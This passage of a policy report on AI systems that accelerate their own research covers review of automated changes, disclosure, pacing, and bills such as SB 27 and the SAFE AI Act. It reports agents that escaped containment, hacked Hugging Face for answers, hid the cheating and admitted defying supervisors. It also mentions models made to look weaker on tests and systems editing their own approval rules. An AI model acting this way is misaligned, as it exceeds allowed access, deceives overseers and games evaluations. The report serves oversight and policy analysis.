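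The team could also let unreviewed changes wait. After 30 days there would be 2,700 in the queue, and the newest would wait 270 days for review, by which time the system would have changed.

Random review is the only low-effort way to estimate the share of changes that are harmful without trusting the software, even though it looks worst in the table. If that share rose from 2% to 10%, the team would find about nine harmful changes in 100 reviews instead of about two.

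A sensible compromise is for people to approve every change to the evaluator, the budget or the system's own permissions, and for automatic tests to check the rest. Saved copies make those other changes easy to undo. If five of the 100 daily changes need approval, the team can spend its other five reviews on a random sample of the rest. The system must not be able to edit the rule that decides which changes need approval, just as Lenat had to prevent EURISKO's rules from changing part of the program.

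If people insist on approving everything, the system can keep accelerating only by making each change bigger, and bigger changes usually take longer to review. Competition makes it hard to keep requiring approval for everything. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They expect human oversight to shrink as AI does more of the research, because less of the work will be in a form people can follow, there will be less time to review it, and companies will be under pressure not to wait. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that each generation of AI increasingly shapes the next, so a fault that reviewers miss could also affect later models.

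### Improving people along with AI

Another way to keep up is to make people better at their part of the work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for building AI specifically to do research with people. They call this co-improvement because people help the AI improve while the AI improves people's knowledge and research skills.

They think co-improvement would be faster than trying to remove people, because AI and people are currently good at different things and AI isn't ready to improve itself alone. The big advances of the past combined new data with new methods, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures made the image-recognition program AlexNet possible. Each took researchers a lot of effort and many failed attempts, so making researchers better at their work should bring the next advance sooner. They also think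 co-improvement would be safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice if the research is going in a bad direction.

Weston and Foerster propose treating collaboration as a skill and training AI for it. They want tests and training data for choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors together, like those companies built for coding before AI got much better at it. They would judge the result by the quality of the research, not by how many papers a system can produce.

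Weston and Foerster argue for this but don't test it experimentally, and their claim that human involvement speeds up research has weakened since they made it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgement, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts on tasks with quick, clear feedback. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, where waiting for a person would only slow the work. The safety case for involving people would remain, but it would require accepting slower progress, which a company racing its competitors might not do.

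Co-improvement would still help with the review problem. If AI tools let the team review 100 changes a day as carefully as it used to review 10, it could go back to checking every change. But the tools would have to improve as fast as the system and be independent enough to catch faults the system misses.

### Whether a narrow direction is safer

Mirendil's founders propose a different way to keep people in charge. They want many organisations to have access to AI that does research, instead of a few companies building systems that are superhuman at everything. Each organisation would improve the AI's work on a particular problem, such as a disease, so the people who know that problem best would choose the direction of the research.

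A narrow research direction has safety advantages. Specialists can judge the results, and progress may level off before it becomes uncontrollable. The system needs fewer permissions, since one that designs battery materials, for example, doesn't need access to anyone's email. Wide access to self-accelerating systems would also make it harder for one company to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

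But an AI given a narrow assignment can still act outside it. During a safety exercise in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This was large-scale reward hacking. Their assignment was limited, but they had general hacking skills and enough access to use them.

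Research in a narrow direction may also produce general abilities, depending largely on what it improves. Making training faster is a narrow assignment, but a better way to train models can improve almost any AI. A better model of how one protein folds, by contrast, is useful to people who study that protein. In Mirendil's plan, the drug company would choose a narrow problem, but the tool it used would be good at AI research in general.

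Nobody knows how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields. The research agent that Weco's AIDE² evolved got much better at weather forecasting, which its training tasks hadn't included, but the forecasting work still involved writing machine-learning code. Running a chemistry laboratory or a political campaign is much further from AI research. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how easily the skills would transfer, and Toner and colleagues note that a delay before they transferred would give governments time to respond. They suggest tracking whether AI needs fewer examples to learn something new, whether training in simulations helps with real tasks, and how well AI can collect its own data.

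A developer can also test its own system, before and after a period of self-improvement, on unrelated skills that could be dangerous, such as hacking or planning biological experiments. If those scores rise along with the target score, choosing a narrow research direction hasn't kept the gains narrow. The tests should cover the underlying model as well as the harness, because a customer may replace the harness.

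Wide access reduces the danger from one very powerful owner but increases the number of places where something can go wrong. If 1,000 organisations each run a research system, 1,000 teams have to review the changes their systems make, and most will know less about AI than the staff of a leading laboratory.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these dangers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

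Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, although 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth.

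Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics said their profession rewards scepticism and has seen many promises about AI fail. Sceptics also pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. The study's figures for this differ, with 17 of 25 in the abstract and half of the 20 who answered clearly in the main text. The most common reason given was that releasing such a model would help competitors, followed by the shortage of computing power. One researcher thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to sell that computing to the public. But companies also have reasons to release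 these models, since they need revenue and have to keep raising money.

The researchers were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual danger. For example, a ban on models that score above 90% on a research test would be easy to enforce, but a model could pass 90% without causing runaway progress, or cause it while scoring 85%. Another participant said that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. Several preferred to make companies report what they are doing, so that policy could adapt.

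The numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through referrals and personal contacts, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. One author sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified them for the study's charts. The interviews also predate nearly all of the evidence from 2026. The arguments about red lines remain more useful than the counts, because every current proposal to limit AI has to address them.

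### What companies should disclose

Governments can't adapt their policies without better information. Toner and colleagues list figures that AI companies could report about their own research:

- how they divide spending among staff, computing power and AI, including the computing used for experiments that AI designed
- which research jobs they are adding or cutting
- how large and difficult the tasks they give to AI are, and how often people review the work
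- whether people keep finding new research tasks that AI can't do
- how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones
- how fast their training methods are improving
- what their researchers say about working with AI

Some of these indicators would give earlier warning than others. Employment figures could come too late, because a company might stop relying on its researchers long before it cut their jobs. Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions and the pace of improvement in training methods as both especially valuable and practical to collect now. But the surveys at Anthropic showed that impressions are hard to trust on their own.

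None of these figures alone can establish self-acceleration, so companies should also report how much their research computing and staff grew over the same period. Toner and colleagues warn that even good data may not settle the argument, because people who disagree about the future also disagree about how AI research works.

The workshop report suggests giving governments the sensitive data and the public a more general account. It also warns that strict legal requirements can backfire, because companies may let their lawyers decide what to share and stop the informal briefings that officials now find useful. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would help in extreme cases, since much of what might worry an employee isn't illegal.

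IFP, a US policy think tank, recommended in August 2026 that companies voluntarily publish most of this information, including how often people review each type of task. The only disclosures it would require by law are serious incidents, how companies manage risks, and the written rules they train their models to follow. IFP argues that competitors already know most of the general technical figures, and that the public interest in the rest outweighs commercial concerns. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a reason to doubt that voluntary publication will be enough.

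The UK government is also relying on cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with companies to develop good practice, which could later become formal standards, and isn't seeking to impose requirements. It warns that faster AI research could produce new abilities before anyone has measured them, assessed their risks or tested safeguards.

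### The case for slowing down

Some people want governments to be able to limit the speed of automated AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" it. The employees included chief executives and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

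The main argument for pacing is that safety research and government action take time, and faster AI research leaves less time for both. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as influencing when AI above a certain ability level is developed in a given place. They would start with limits inside the United States. One objection is that China would overtake American companies that had to slow down. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce China's advantage, but it wouldn't slow the progress that Chinese companies make by themselves.

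IFP found good evidence for the letter's claim that AI is taking over more AI research, but thought the claims about danger and pacing rested more on qualitative arguments. It also stressed that a slowdown could delay benefits such as cures for diseases. Its own version of pacing would take effect only if research passed a danger threshold set in advance. Companies would then have an incentive to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. IFP thinks planning now would reduce the chance of a panicked response later, such as a broad ban on data centres.

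### What US proposals would restrict

None of the main US proposals was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Other bills would ban certain systems, collect information or limit computing power:

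| Proposal | What it would do | What a regulator would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until there are safety rules | Whether AI matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| SAFE AI Act | Allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | The rate of capability gain |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Whether the model is safe to release |
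| FRONTIER Act | Require reports on risks from models in internal use | Whether the reports are accurate and complete |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Let federal evaluators ask for figures on AI-driven development | How much work AI does without human review |
| SB 27 (California) | Limit computing for AI research and delay the use of new models in it | Where computing power goes and when each model last changed |

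On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban. Breaking it could mean up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the bill's ban as permanent and its pause as temporary.

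A regulator would struggle to apply this definition. Suppose a model beats skilled people on 80 of 100 tasks and fails badly on the other 20. The summary doesn't specify whether 80 is enough, or whether "human" means an average person or an expert. To decide whether a weaker model could easily be modified, the regulator would have to try modifying it. Nobody can directly test whether AI could overthrow a government, so the regulator would have to judge from tests of separate skills such as hacking and persuasion.

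The ban could also miss a self-accelerating system that was superhuman in only one area of research. According to Reason's November 2026 report on the bill, Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would come closer to covering the feedback loop, but if it defined recursive self-improvement as fully automated, a company might avoid it by having one person approve each new version. The regulator would then have to judge whether that person was really reviewing the versions.

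Of the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act targets acceleration most directly. It is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. According to Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Current measurements are too uncertain to enforce a precise limit. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the law allowed companies to progress at most 1.5 times as fast as before, Anthropic could be complying or far over the limit, and these estimates couldn't settle which. A company could also make its models look weaker on the official test. Evaluators inside the company and a wide range of tests would make this harder, but the limit would still have to allow for a large error. Most of the act's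 measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but a company can use a model in its own research for months before then. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. IFP reports that the version introduced in July 2026 would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate AI research. That wording may exclude many models, because most research agents work on tasks people give them.

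The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, request companies' estimates of how much work AI does without human review and the methods behind those estimates. The center would also test models before release to see how well they can do AI research. The estimates would be useful, but they measure how much work is automated, not how much research is speeding up. They are also easy to distort, because a company could count 100 changes as reviewed even if a person only skimmed them before clicking "approve". Asking how long reviewers spent and how many changes they rejected would make the estimates much more informative.

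California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would restrict computing power and model use, which are easier to measure. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set share of their computing power for frontier AI research. They would also have to wait for a set time after changing a model before using it to speed up their research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the waiting time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*.

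A waiting period lengthens the development cycle, which can slow acceleration a great deal. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, a gain could grow at most fivefold a year with three-month cycles. Adding a three-month wait to each cycle would cut that maximum to 2.25-fold.

The limit on computing power would work differently. It would cap the percentage of a company's computing that can go to research. Suppose a company uses 60% for research and the law allows 30%. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, halving the computing for experiments alone would cut the pace by 27%, and halving the AI research labour as well would cut it by 50%. But if the company then doubled its total computing power, it could do as much research as before.

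The bill has important loopholes. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to switch to smaller models for research. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so a model as cheap as Mirendil-Base could fall below the threshold. Large developers could also let startups use their newest models for the research and then benefit from the results.

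Regulators could check chip use and dates more easily than whether a system is superintelligent, but they would need access to the records. Under SB 27, developers could choose how to measure their computing power, and independent verification of their reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect. An international agreement would be even harder to verify, because each country would need to know what the others were doing inside their data centres. IFP therefore wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and develop the necessary technology before anyone has to rely on such an agreement.
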